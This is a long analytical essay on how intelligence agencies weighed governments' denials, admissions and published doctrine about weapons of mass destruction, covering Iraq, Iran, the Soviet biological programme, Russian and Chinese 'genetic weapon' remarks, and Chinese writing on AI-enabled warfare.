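In 2002 Iraq again denied having such weapons, and this time it was telling the truth. It had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, according to a seminar notice from the Belfer Center. But the United Nations would lift sanctions only if Iraq could show that it had disarmed, and Iraq had not properly documented the destruction. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the harm from destroying the weapons in secret to the harm from invading Kuwait.

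Iraq then found that confessing did not help. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Officials who feared what he would reveal planted boxes of previously hidden weapons documents on his chicken farm and led UN inspectors to them. The inspectors noticed that dirt and pebbles had been thrown over the boxes to make them look long abandoned. The documents were real and informative, but they also proved that Iraq had been deceiving the inspectors for four years, and inspections became more aggressive. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), further revelations and continued denial both made an end to sanctions unlikely.

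Iraqi statements became much more accurate after this. In a 2006 review quoted by SASS Institute (2012), the CIA concluded that Iraq's claims were mostly true by late 1995, and that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether the country had changed.

### How the October 2002 Estimate treated Baghdad's word

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on one question. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes, but attributed this to Baghdad's "vigorous denial and deception efforts" and judged that they were seeing only part of what existed.

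In its public assessment, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the CIA used Iraqi statements selectively. It acknowledged that Iraq's declarations became more accurate between 1991 and 1998, but credited this entirely to outside pressure and found "no credible proof" that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles. Yet it treated Iraqi media reports of Saddam meeting nuclear scientists as a sign that he wanted to revive the nuclear programme. The same government controlled both the declarations and the media, but analysts were readier to believe it when its words suggested guilt.

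Readers of the public version also saw fewer doubts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) listed sentences missing from it, including the admission about lacking specific information. (A milder form of that admission survived further into the text.)

The clearest example of the problem is a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called Iraq's explanation a "cover story". The presidential commission that investigated the failure concluded in *Case Study* (2005), its chapter on Iraq, that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. The Iraq Survey Group later decided that 81-millimetre rockets were the best explanation for the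 tubes.

Probability theory rules out this way of reasoning. An analyst's estimate before hearing an answer must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that the tubes are for centrifuges and moves to 85% when Iraq says "rockets". That analyst must have been ready to drop below 80% if Iraq had said something else. But a confession would have raised the estimate too, and silence probably would have as well, in which case the analyst is not using Iraq's replies as evidence.

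The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, partly because Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep its purchases of the tubes secret. This was a better clue than anything Iraq said about the tubes, because a state buying parts for a secret bomb would probably try to hide them. But the bureau was partly wrong too, since it still believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons-related capabilities. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

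The commission complained that analysts' suspicion of the government "hardened into a presumption" and that they then wanted proof of innocence. It did not blame them for starting out suspicious, since the government had used chemical weapons and lied about its programmes for years.

### What could have changed their minds

After the Estimate appeared, Iraq let UN inspectors back in, which was more informative than another denial. They made 731 inspections at 411 sites between late November 2002 and 18 March 2003. Duelfer later called this a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

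Suppose, with invented figures, that a very suspicious analyst was 90% sure of a stockpile in October. If a state with a stockpile would have let inspectors back into its sites 20% of the time and a disarmed state 80% of the time, their return should have cut the estimate to 69%. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding a real stockpile, their failure to find one should have brought even this analyst down to 47% by the time of the invasion.

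US officials interpreted new evidence to fit their existing theory that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Powell presented this as concealment. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study found he had misread the order, which was part of an attempt to cooperate with the inspectors and looked sinister because of Saddam's record.

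South Africa shows how a state can convince others that it has disarmed. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. The announcement was more credible because it was a damaging admission. His government also opened its records and sites to the IAEA, which confirmed the account. Iraq had fewer records to offer, and Saddam Hussein was afraid to be open.

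### Whether Saddam wanted Iran to keep guessing

Duelfer found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his banned weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. But he had no written strategy or group of planners, and mentioned the goal only occasionally to close associates. By this report's definitions, he had a wish but no programme. The intelligence agencies had judged his ambitions roughly correctly, but wrongly inferred from them that he had weapons factories.

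Duelfer also concluded that Saddam never reconciled his need to convince the UN that he had disarmed with his wish to hide his weakness from Iran. The report describes a "public posture" of retaining the weapons, and says Saddam believed that the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion "gave pause to Iran".

Saddam misled his own side as well. Before December 2002 he told his generals that he had "something in his hand". When he then told them that Iraq had no such weapons, morale fell quickly. Just before the war he told ministers to resist for a week and leave the rest to him, and some took this to mean that he had a secret weapon. An American spy among those generals could have honestly but wrongly reported that Iraq had such weapons.

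The standard explanation, that Saddam bluffed to deter Iran, rests on weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Duelfer report's main witness for deliberate deception was Ali Hasan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali"), whom the report elsewhere describes as evasive on most sensitive subjects. Al-Majid also said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Many other prisoners had reason to slant their accounts.

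Fear for Saddam's life explains much of the obstruction at least as well, without assuming a clever strategy. He believed that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, and in late 1998 he kept them out of a party headquarters for that reason. His security services also hid papers about his family, political prisoners and illegal purchases of conventional weapons. To outsiders, all of this looked like an effort to hide nerve gas. Both motives were probably at work.

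### Iran's halted weapons effort

After Iraq, American agencies drew finer distinctions in their assessments of Iran. In a November 2007 Estimate they judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined the programme as work on designing and building a weapon, along with secret uranium work. The definition excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared to the IAEA. Iran had resumed that enrichment in 2006 and was expanding it.

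The distinction mattered because enrichment is the slowest part of making a bomb and also produces fuel for power stations. A country can stop designing warheads and still get closer to a bomb by enriching uranium. Many readers took the headline to mean that the danger had passed, and critics complained that the most important activity was in a footnote. But the agencies also wrote that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon, and that they did not know whether it intended to build one. In 2005 they had been highly confident that it was determined to do so.

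Later evidence largely supports the judgement about 2003. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, but the agency found no credible signs of any after 2009. Iran's repeated claim that it had never sought a weapon was therefore false, though its denial that it was building one in 2007 was probably true.

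A government in that position may behave as Iraq did. Iran cleared and landscaped a suspected former test site at Parchin while refusing access, and many took this as a sign of continuing work. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* discusses the journalist Scott Peterson's suggestion that Iran may have been erasing traces of old work to save face. The clean-up was good evidence that something had happened at Parchin, but it gave little indication of when.

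### Khamenei's ruling and the end of a taboo

Iranian officials often cited a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989. In 2005 they told the IAEA that he had forbidden the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons. His own later statements vary from general condemnations of the weapons to a widely cited 2010 message that specifically calls their use forbidden.

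Khamenei had reason to keep to the ruling, because openly breaking it would have damaged his authority as a religious leader. The ruling is also consistent with the halt in 2003. But a Shia jurist can revise a ruling when circumstances change, and a successor can issue a different one. In 2021 Iran's intelligence minister cited the fatwa and then warned that a cornered cat may behave differently from a free one. The fatwa is best read as useful evidence, though far from a guarantee, that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb and would have found it awkward to do so.

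By 2024 senior Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons openly. In February Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country's position to having all the parts of a car. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would change its doctrine if its existence were threatened.

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran's decades-long taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public had eroded over the previous year, and that this had probably emboldened those in its leadership who wanted them. In the same testimony she said that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. These judgements are compatible because she treated the public talk as evidence of an argument inside the government, and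 relied on other evidence to judge whether a weapon had been ordered. Kharrazi's remark could equally have been meant to deter Israel.

### How the nuclear agency used the remarks

The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete, which is a narrower job than an intelligence service's. A state does not violate its safeguards agreement by saying it could build a bomb, because the agreement covers material and facilities rather than knowledge or statements.

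In its 2024 reports, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that public statements in Iran about its technical ability to make nuclear weapons "only increase" the director general's concerns about Iran's declarations. The agency already had concerns because it had found unexplained uranium particles at undeclared sites and Iran had limited its access since 2021. Officials' claims to have every part of a weapon gave the agency one more reason to ask whether Iran had done undeclared work, but it did not present the remarks as proof of a violation.

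This seems the right weight to give them. When the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, it relied on Iran's failure to account for undeclared material and activities.

### After the wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel said it had intelligence that Iran had made secret progress towards a weapon, but published little of that intelligence. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony and said that Iran had been very close to a bomb. The dispute was partly about what "close" meant. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, so it could be close to being able to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

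The attacks made that capability harder to measure. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors had still not verified what had happened to the 60% uranium when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Iraq Survey Group learned what Saddam had intended from captured files and months of interviews with his ministers, but air strikes don't give outsiders that kind of evidence about past decisions. The war may also have changed Iran's intentions, since Kharrazi had named a threat to the country's existence as the condition for building a bomb, so statements from before June 2025 are now a poor guide to what Iran wants.

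### How often American estimates were right

The error about Iraq, though the most famous, is not typical. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) found that close to 80% of testable American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 were correct. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, an assessment counted as correct if analysts gave an event more than even odds and it happened in time, or less than even odds and it did not. Another 54 assessments were too vague to score.

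| Period | Testable assessments | Correct | Correct when predicting that a state would seek the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 44% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 84% |
| Both | 199 | 78% | 69% |

Because most countries never seek nuclear weapons, someone who always answered "no" would have been right about 63% of the time, on the appendix's numbers. The analysts of 1957–58 did worse than that, largely because they expected allies such as Italy and Japan to go nuclear. Those of the 1960s did much better. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and argues that new satellites cannot explain it because they mostly photographed other countries. A check on a 1974 estimate found it 89% correct.

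Bollfrass reports an even better record in Good Authority, with American and British estimates right well over 90% of the time and continental European ones wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. *Misestimation*, a 2014 article by Montgomery and Mount, assesses the record less favourably. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper, calls it "uneven", with some programmes overestimated and others underestimated. The studies count different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, an intelligence service can judge correctly that Pakistan wants a bomb but misjudge by years when it will have one.

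Bollfrass also found that formal diplomatic commitments were very informative. Analysts looked at which restrictions a government refused to accept and asked what it might be trying to keep possible, rather than simply believing the commitments. A government can lose goodwill by refusing a restriction, while it gives up almost nothing by making a general promise of peaceful intentions.

| Case | What leaders or officials said | What analysts concluded | What was true |
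|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1946–64 | The bomb is a paper tiger | China was building one, but would probably not test in 1964 | China began its programme in 1955 and tested in October 1964 |
| India, 1974 | The explosion was peaceful | India could now make weapons, whatever it called the device | The device was a bomb, but India delayed building an arsenal |
| Pakistan, 1980s | The programme had no military purpose | Pakistan was seeking a bomb | The denial was false |
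| North Korea, 1992 | It had separated plutonium once | Inspectors found signs of several separations | The declaration was false, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1990 | It had no nuclear weapons programme | A bomb was unlikely before the late 1990s | Iraq was within a few years of one by January 1991 |
| Iraq, 2002 | It had no banned weapons | It had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | The denial was essentially true, apart from missiles that exceeded the permitted range |
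| Iran, 2007 | It had never sought a bomb | It had halted a weapons programme in 2003 and kept the option open | The denial was false about the past and probably true about the present |
| Iran, 2024–25 | It could build a bomb but had not decided to | Khamenei had not authorised one, though its advocates were growing bolder | The enriched uranium was real, but no public evidence settles whether anyone had ordered a bomb |

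## What denials and doctrine showed about biological weapons

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a state has enriched it, but biological weapons leave much less to measure because almost everything needed to make one also has a peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and had 189 members by December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Article I of the convention bans any germ or toxin of a kind or amount that a state cannot justify by peaceful needs, such as testing vaccines, along with equipment designed to spread it in war. The convention does not list specific forbidden germs.

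Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a laboratory may grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but its staff would break the treaty if they used the same equipment to fill bombs. The Convention has no inspectors to check which they are doing, and members only submit yearly declarations about their work. The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) acknowledges that the United States still finds it hard to tell some of Iran's permitted health and defence research from work that the Convention would prohibit.

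### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

The Soviet Union signed the Convention on the day it opened and became one of the three governments that keep its official texts. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the largest biological weapons programme in history. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) includes a 1992 memorandum based on accounts from people who had worked in the programme. These people recalled that in the early 1970s the programme began to engineer antibiotic-resistant germs and moved weapons research into civilian institutes. American analysts suspected some military sites at the time but knew little of the civilian network.

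In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. The CIA first heard rumours of the outbreak that October from a Soviet émigré. Its analysts considered an accident at a weapons laboratory one of several possible explanations and judged the evidence insufficient. After more reports appeared in the European press in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

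By March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* had found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, and nearly all the agencies agreed. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing weapons.

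The committee argued, among other things, that Soviet officials had said nothing about the outbreak, although they usually announced natural epidemics. This is a good use of silence as evidence, because the analysts knew what the Soviet government normally did. Suppose, with invented figures, that it announced 70% of natural outbreaks but would have announced only 10% of military accidents. Silence would then be three times as likely after an accident as after a natural outbreak, and would raise the probability of an accident from 30% to about 56%.

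The Soviet government broke its silence later that month and blamed contaminated meat. The story was plausible because anthrax was common in the area's livestock and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. American analysts replied that the deaths had continued for nearly two months, which they thought one cause could not explain. They proposed that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten meat from infected cattle.

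The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, to review the evidence. Meselson noticed that the intelligence reports described no cases of intestinal anthrax, which the second half of the agencies' explanation required, and he came to doubt the reports' sources. He also had reason to doubt the agencies, which had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, an accusation that proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to the United States at Meselson's invitation, and he called their account "completely plausible".

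He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Russia in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes between the lungs. His team mapped where the victims had been and reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. Studies from the 1950s had already found that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so a single release could account for all the deaths. The intelligence agencies had correctly identified the source of the anthrax but were partly wrong about how it killed people.

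None of this settled why the anthrax was there. Meselson's estimate that less than a gram had escaped would fit lawful defensive research, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 estimate of up to 10 kilograms would not. People who had worked in the programme gave better evidence on this point than the map of victims did, because they said the site was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. They also said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

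### A defector and a president

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described the network of civilian institutes and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Western agencies had mostly been watching military sites, and they learned from him that the programme was far larger than they had thought. Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders privately. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive.

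Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, made the next major admission. As president of Russia, he told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In an interview that spring he said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," and explained that his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would obey the Convention.

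Yeltsin's confession was less damaging to him than it looked, because he was mainly accusing the army and the KGB, and he wanted Western goodwill. But he also made a claim that outsiders could later check, that the laboratories had moved elsewhere after the outbreak. In 1995 American officials visited Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had built a replacement plant able to make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Even the Reagan administration had understated the problem, though it had accused Moscow of cheating throughout the 1980s.

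The president's admission evidently did not bind the defence ministry, which had kept the secret and later resumed its denials. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior ministry official, said that Compound 19 had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines.

### The renunciation Moscow did not believe

By contrast, President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The army destroyed its biological agents over the next few years, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, became a cancer research laboratory.

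The United States really had renounced biological weapons, but Soviet officials reportedly did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled in his memoir that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. He changed his mind after touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

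Soviet disbelief was mistaken but understandable. Destroying a stock of germs is a weaker signal than scrapping missiles, because a state that keeps a few vials and its trained staff can grow a new stock within months. The United States could therefore have destroyed its stock while secretly planning to rebuild it, and lost fairly little. The CIA also kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, as Congress revealed in 1975. Raymond Garthoff, the former CIA analyst who had debated Soviet nuclear doctrine with Pipes, later reported that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme. If so, American intelligence was undermining its own government's promise to give up biological weapons.

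This misunderstanding does not fully explain the Soviet programme. Soviet biologists were also lobbying for money to catch up with Western genetics, and pointing to military uses was a good way to get it. But in the American case, as in Iraq's in 2002, a true statement failed to convince a suspicious listener because the speaker had not provided any good way to check it.

### Putin's "genetic" weapons

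Two more recent texts are now routinely cited as evidence that Russia and China want biological weapons. The first is *Being strong* (Putin, 2012), an article on defence that Vladimir Putin published in the newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* on 20 February 2012, two weeks before a presidential election. He predicted that weapons using different physical principles would appear "in a more remote future", and listed "beam, geophysical, wave, genetic, psychophysical and other types".

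Putin did not say who would build them. The sentence comes from a passage about estimating threats 30 to 50 years ahead. Later in the article he listed what Russia would buy in the next decade, including more than 400 intercontinental missiles and 2,300 tanks, but no genetic weapons. In context, the sentence reads more like a forecast than a plan. However, Putin also wrote that the new weapons would be more "acceptable" than nuclear ones politically and militarily, which is an odd way to warn about a type of weapon that Russia had promised never to make.

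A shortened version for foreign readers, HuffPost UK's *Being Strong*, leaves the sentence out. This doesn't seem to be concealment, because the page directs readers to the full English text on the prime minister's website.

A month later, Defence Minister Anatoly Serdyukov went further, promising Putin in a meeting a plan to carry out 28 tasks drawn from Putin's essays. The journalist David Hoffman found in the Russian government's transcript that these tasks included developing "genetic" weapons and the others on Putin's list. This is closer to evidence of a planned program, since a minister was promising work to a deadline. But Serdyukov was repeating Putin's list almost word for word, including mind-affecting weapons, and the government put the transcript online. A state that had just ordered a banned weapon would be unlikely to announce it that way. Three months earlier, Russia had also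 assured the Convention's other members that it was fully meeting its obligations.

Russian critics thought the two men had muddled their terms. According to The Moscow Times (2013), Soviet officers coined "weapons based on new physical principles" in the 1980s for things like directed-energy weapons. The military analyst Alexander Khramchikhin pointed out that genetic weapons hardly fit that description and that international law would ban them. *Time* magazine's *Is Moscow Developing Super Duper Secret Mega Weapons?* (2012) quotes a retired KGB general, Vladimir Rubanov, who regarded the talk as bait for foreign intelligence services. In *The Miracle-Industrial Complex*, Golts (2012) saw it as a way to attract state funds, and expected billions of roubles to go to pointless research. If Golts was right, the statement was evidence that Russia would fund such research, though not necessarily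 that it would get a weapon from it.

Putin and others have also presented genetic weapons as something foreigners might use against Russia. Global Voices' *In Offhand Remark, Putin Says Someone Is Harvesting Russians' Biological Material* (2017) reports that a senator responded to the remark by saying that scenarios for biological war against Russia were "undoubtedly being worked out". Such fears support reading the 2012 article as a warning, though a government that believes its enemies are building a weapon may want one too.

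Later writers have often dropped the context. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* says Putin predicted that new instruments would surpass nuclear weapons, but he wrote that they would be as effective and would exist alongside them. Biberman's *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) discusses the article and then describes a construction boom at more than two dozen institutes that once belonged to the Soviet biological and chemical weapons complex. The construction would deserve attention even if Putin had never written the article. The article is weak evidence of the construction's purpose, because a leader could make such forecasts whether the state was repairing old institutes for vaccine research or for weapons.

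### "Specific ethnic genetic attacks"

The Chinese text is the 2017 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defense University's textbook. It added a section on biology as a domain of military struggle, which mentions the possibility of "specific ethnic genetic attacks" (特定种族基因攻击), meaning genetic attacks on particular ethnic groups. Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the university, used the same words in a book he published that year.

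Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Biotech Frontier* calls the discussion troubling but says the phrase refers to a possibility. Foreign accounts mostly quote these eight characters with little of the surrounding text. The characters do not specify who would carry out the attacks, and a textbook on strategy might mention such a weapon because China either wanted or feared it.

English-language commentators have nonetheless drawn firm conclusions. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2020) asserted that the 2017 edition had turned theory "into doctrine" and that China was "evidently eager" to violate the Convention. But the book is teaching material and contains no orders. In National Review, Paul Dabbar, a former US energy official, treated Zhang's book as a declaration of interest in biological weapons. The quoted passages describe biotechnology as showing signs of "an offensive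 capability" and mention ethnic genetic attacks as a possibility, but they do not state that China wants to carry them out.

The benign reading of the phrase also has problems, because other Chinese military writing discusses similar weapons. Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019) lists Chinese military writing on biological warfare going back to a 2010 book, *War for Biological Dominance*. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a researcher at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences who thought genetic weapons had many advantages over older biological ones. The glossary to Wortzel (2022), in *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement*, includes a Chinese phrase describing ethnic weapons as the most effective kind, but also one about the "spear" and "shield" of national biosecurity defence. Other Chinese military experts have called a related idea mistaken.

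Most human genetic variation lies within ethnic groups rather than between them, so a germ that reliably killed one group and spared another would be extremely hard to make. The writings are decent evidence that some Chinese officers take biological warfare seriously as a subject, but poor evidence that anyone has ordered a weapon, because an army that was only worried about such weapons would study them too.

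### What the compliance reports use

The State Department's 2025 report lists four likely signs of a biological weapons programme: work on agents or on the means of spreading them, facilities for producing them, actual or attempted use, and "training, doctrine, or plans for use". Published doctrine could therefore count, but the public sections on Russia and China cite neither Putin's article nor the Chinese textbook.

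The department concludes that Russia has an offensive programme, inherited from the Soviet one. It points to the costly renovation of a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, which once turned viruses into weapons, and to Russia's failure ever to declare its military sites. It is more cautious about China, finding that toxin research at military medical institutes and an old weapons programme that China has never admitted raise "concerns".

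The passage on Iran distinguishes intention from decision unusually clearly. The department judges that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn lawful research to weapons if its leaders asked. The department says it does not know whether they have issued a directive to keep that option open.

Readers still have to take much of this on trust. The department keeps further information in classified versions, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The same government was right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain within a few years of each other, so its confidence alone doesn't prove a claim. Still, it apparently did not think the two famous quotations would strengthen its public argument.

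### What doctrine left out

The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Soviet military books contained little evidence of it and described biological weapons mainly as something the West might use. The best-known exception came in 1956, before the Convention, when Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, told a party congress that a future war would involve chemical and "bacteriological" weapons. American supporters of biological weapons quoted this for years as a statement of Soviet plans, although Zhukov was predicting what a war started by the West would look like.

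Soviet nuclear doctrine was far more visible because nuclear weapons were legal for the Soviet Union and thousands of officers had to learn how to fight with them. Far fewer people need to know how to use a banned weapon, and publishing a manual for it would reveal the violation. Suppose that 2% of states with a secret biological programme show some sign of it in their public doctrine, and that 1% of innocent states publish something similar. Finding no sign would then lower the estimated probability that a state has a programme only from 20% to 19.8%. Such silence is weak evidence because governments don't normally announce that they are violating a treaty. The silence about Sverdlovsk was informative because Soviet officials normally announced epidemics.

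Most military AI is legal, so armies can write about it freely, and if a major power's doctrine never mentioned AI, the omission would be unusual enough to count as evidence. This does not hold for uses that a government has publicly renounced. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If either country secretly handed part of that decision to a machine, its published doctrine would probably still promise human control, and outsiders would be more likely to learn the truth from an accident or a defector than from doctrine.

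## What Chinese military writings on intelligentized warfare show

The PLA publishes a great deal about military AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 2,513 PLA Daily articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in 2025, nearly seven a day, up from 967 in 2018. Few people outside China could read them all, so researchers have surveyed large batches. Their surveys show fairly clearly which problems Chinese officers hope AI will solve, but reveal much less about which AI systems the PLA could use in a war today.

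### From AlphaGo to the party congresses

Much of the idea came from watching the United States. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel began what became known as the "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to use new technology to counter the growing strength of China and Russia. The first two offsets, nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons from the 1970s, made up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and human-machine teams at the centre of the new strategy. Chinese officers followed it closely and also came to write often about human-machine teams.

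In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go is an old Chinese game that strategists often compare with war, and that spring *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that officers were still using Go to make arguments about war in 2023. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned without studying any human games, and one PLA Daily article reasoned that AI could likewise predict future wars without learning from human experience of war. The comparison is weak because, unlike in war, the rules of Go are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times.

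Xi Jinping took up the idea in October 2017, when he told the party congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Takagi mistakenly writes that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept, but *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) quotes the sentence from Xi's report. By Takagi's count, Xi mentioned intelligentization three times at the 2022 congress. The leadership's interest therefore grew between the two congresses.

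| Year | Text | How it described war or the PLA's task |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Defence white paper | "Informatized local wars" |
| 2017 | Xi's report to the party congress | Faster "development of military intelligentization" |
| 2019 | Defence white paper | War is moving towards informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" |
| 2020 | National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* | Informatized local wars with increasingly apparent intelligentized features |
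| 2022 | Xi's report to the party congress | Faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" |
| 2026 | The PLA's official dictionary of military terms | Joint operations "under future informatized conditions" |

Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, points out that the Chinese government added a new form of war to its account of the future in the four years between the two white papers. But the official texts have moved slowly since then. The most recent is the dictionary, which PLA Daily reported on 29 November 2026 was being issued to the whole force. The editors changed more than 80% of the 2011 edition's content and added entries such as "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology", but one of the experts who compiled it still described the wars it prepares for as informatized.

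The essays in the same newspaper are less consistent. On 1 October 2026, PLA Daily's "Military rules before algorithms" (军规先于算法) said intelligentized war was only beginning to appear, and warned that better technology does not turn into fighting power by itself. On 27 October, another PLA Daily essay said a deep shift from informatized to intelligentized war was already under way. A week later, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) ("A brief analysis of how AI adds to combat power") said AI was entering military affairs at "rapid speed". An analyst could support almost any view of the timetable by choosing one of the three. The dictionary deserves more weight because the whole force has to use it. However, an entry for swarm attacks doesn't show that the PLA can carry one out, since officers also need words for what an enemy might do.

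Chinese officers also disagree about how new this kind of war would be. Iida describes one group, including Li Minghai of the National Defense University, that expects a change as sharp as the one brought by gunpowder or the steam engine. Others treat AI as the next stage of informatization, and two instructors at an infantry college called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". The disagreement matters in practice because an army that expects a revolution has reason to reorganise itself around machines, while one that expects more of the same can add AI to the networks and weapons it is already buying.

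### What officers expect AI to do

The most common claim is that AI will speed up decisions. Chinese writers use an American model, the OODA loop, in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster gains the initiative. They also write a great deal about the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to hitting it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), quotes Major General Zeng Haiqing, who expects AI to make "instant kills" possible. Two writers from an air defence brigade describe how this might work. A system would publish a list of targets in real time, compare what every available weapon could do to them, and allocate the work, so commanders would no longer assign a weapon to each target in advance. The two writers call this 派单, the term Chinese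 taxi and delivery apps use for sending an order to a driver.

Chinese military writers also expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), one of the PLA's main technical universities, expect these systems to become as numerous as crewed ones and then become the "main actors" in war. Zeng imagines cheap drones, vehicles and submarines that divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm the enemy's defences. Some of the writers in Takagi's survey want unmanned weapons to control the deep sea and attack ships from below, which they think would let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

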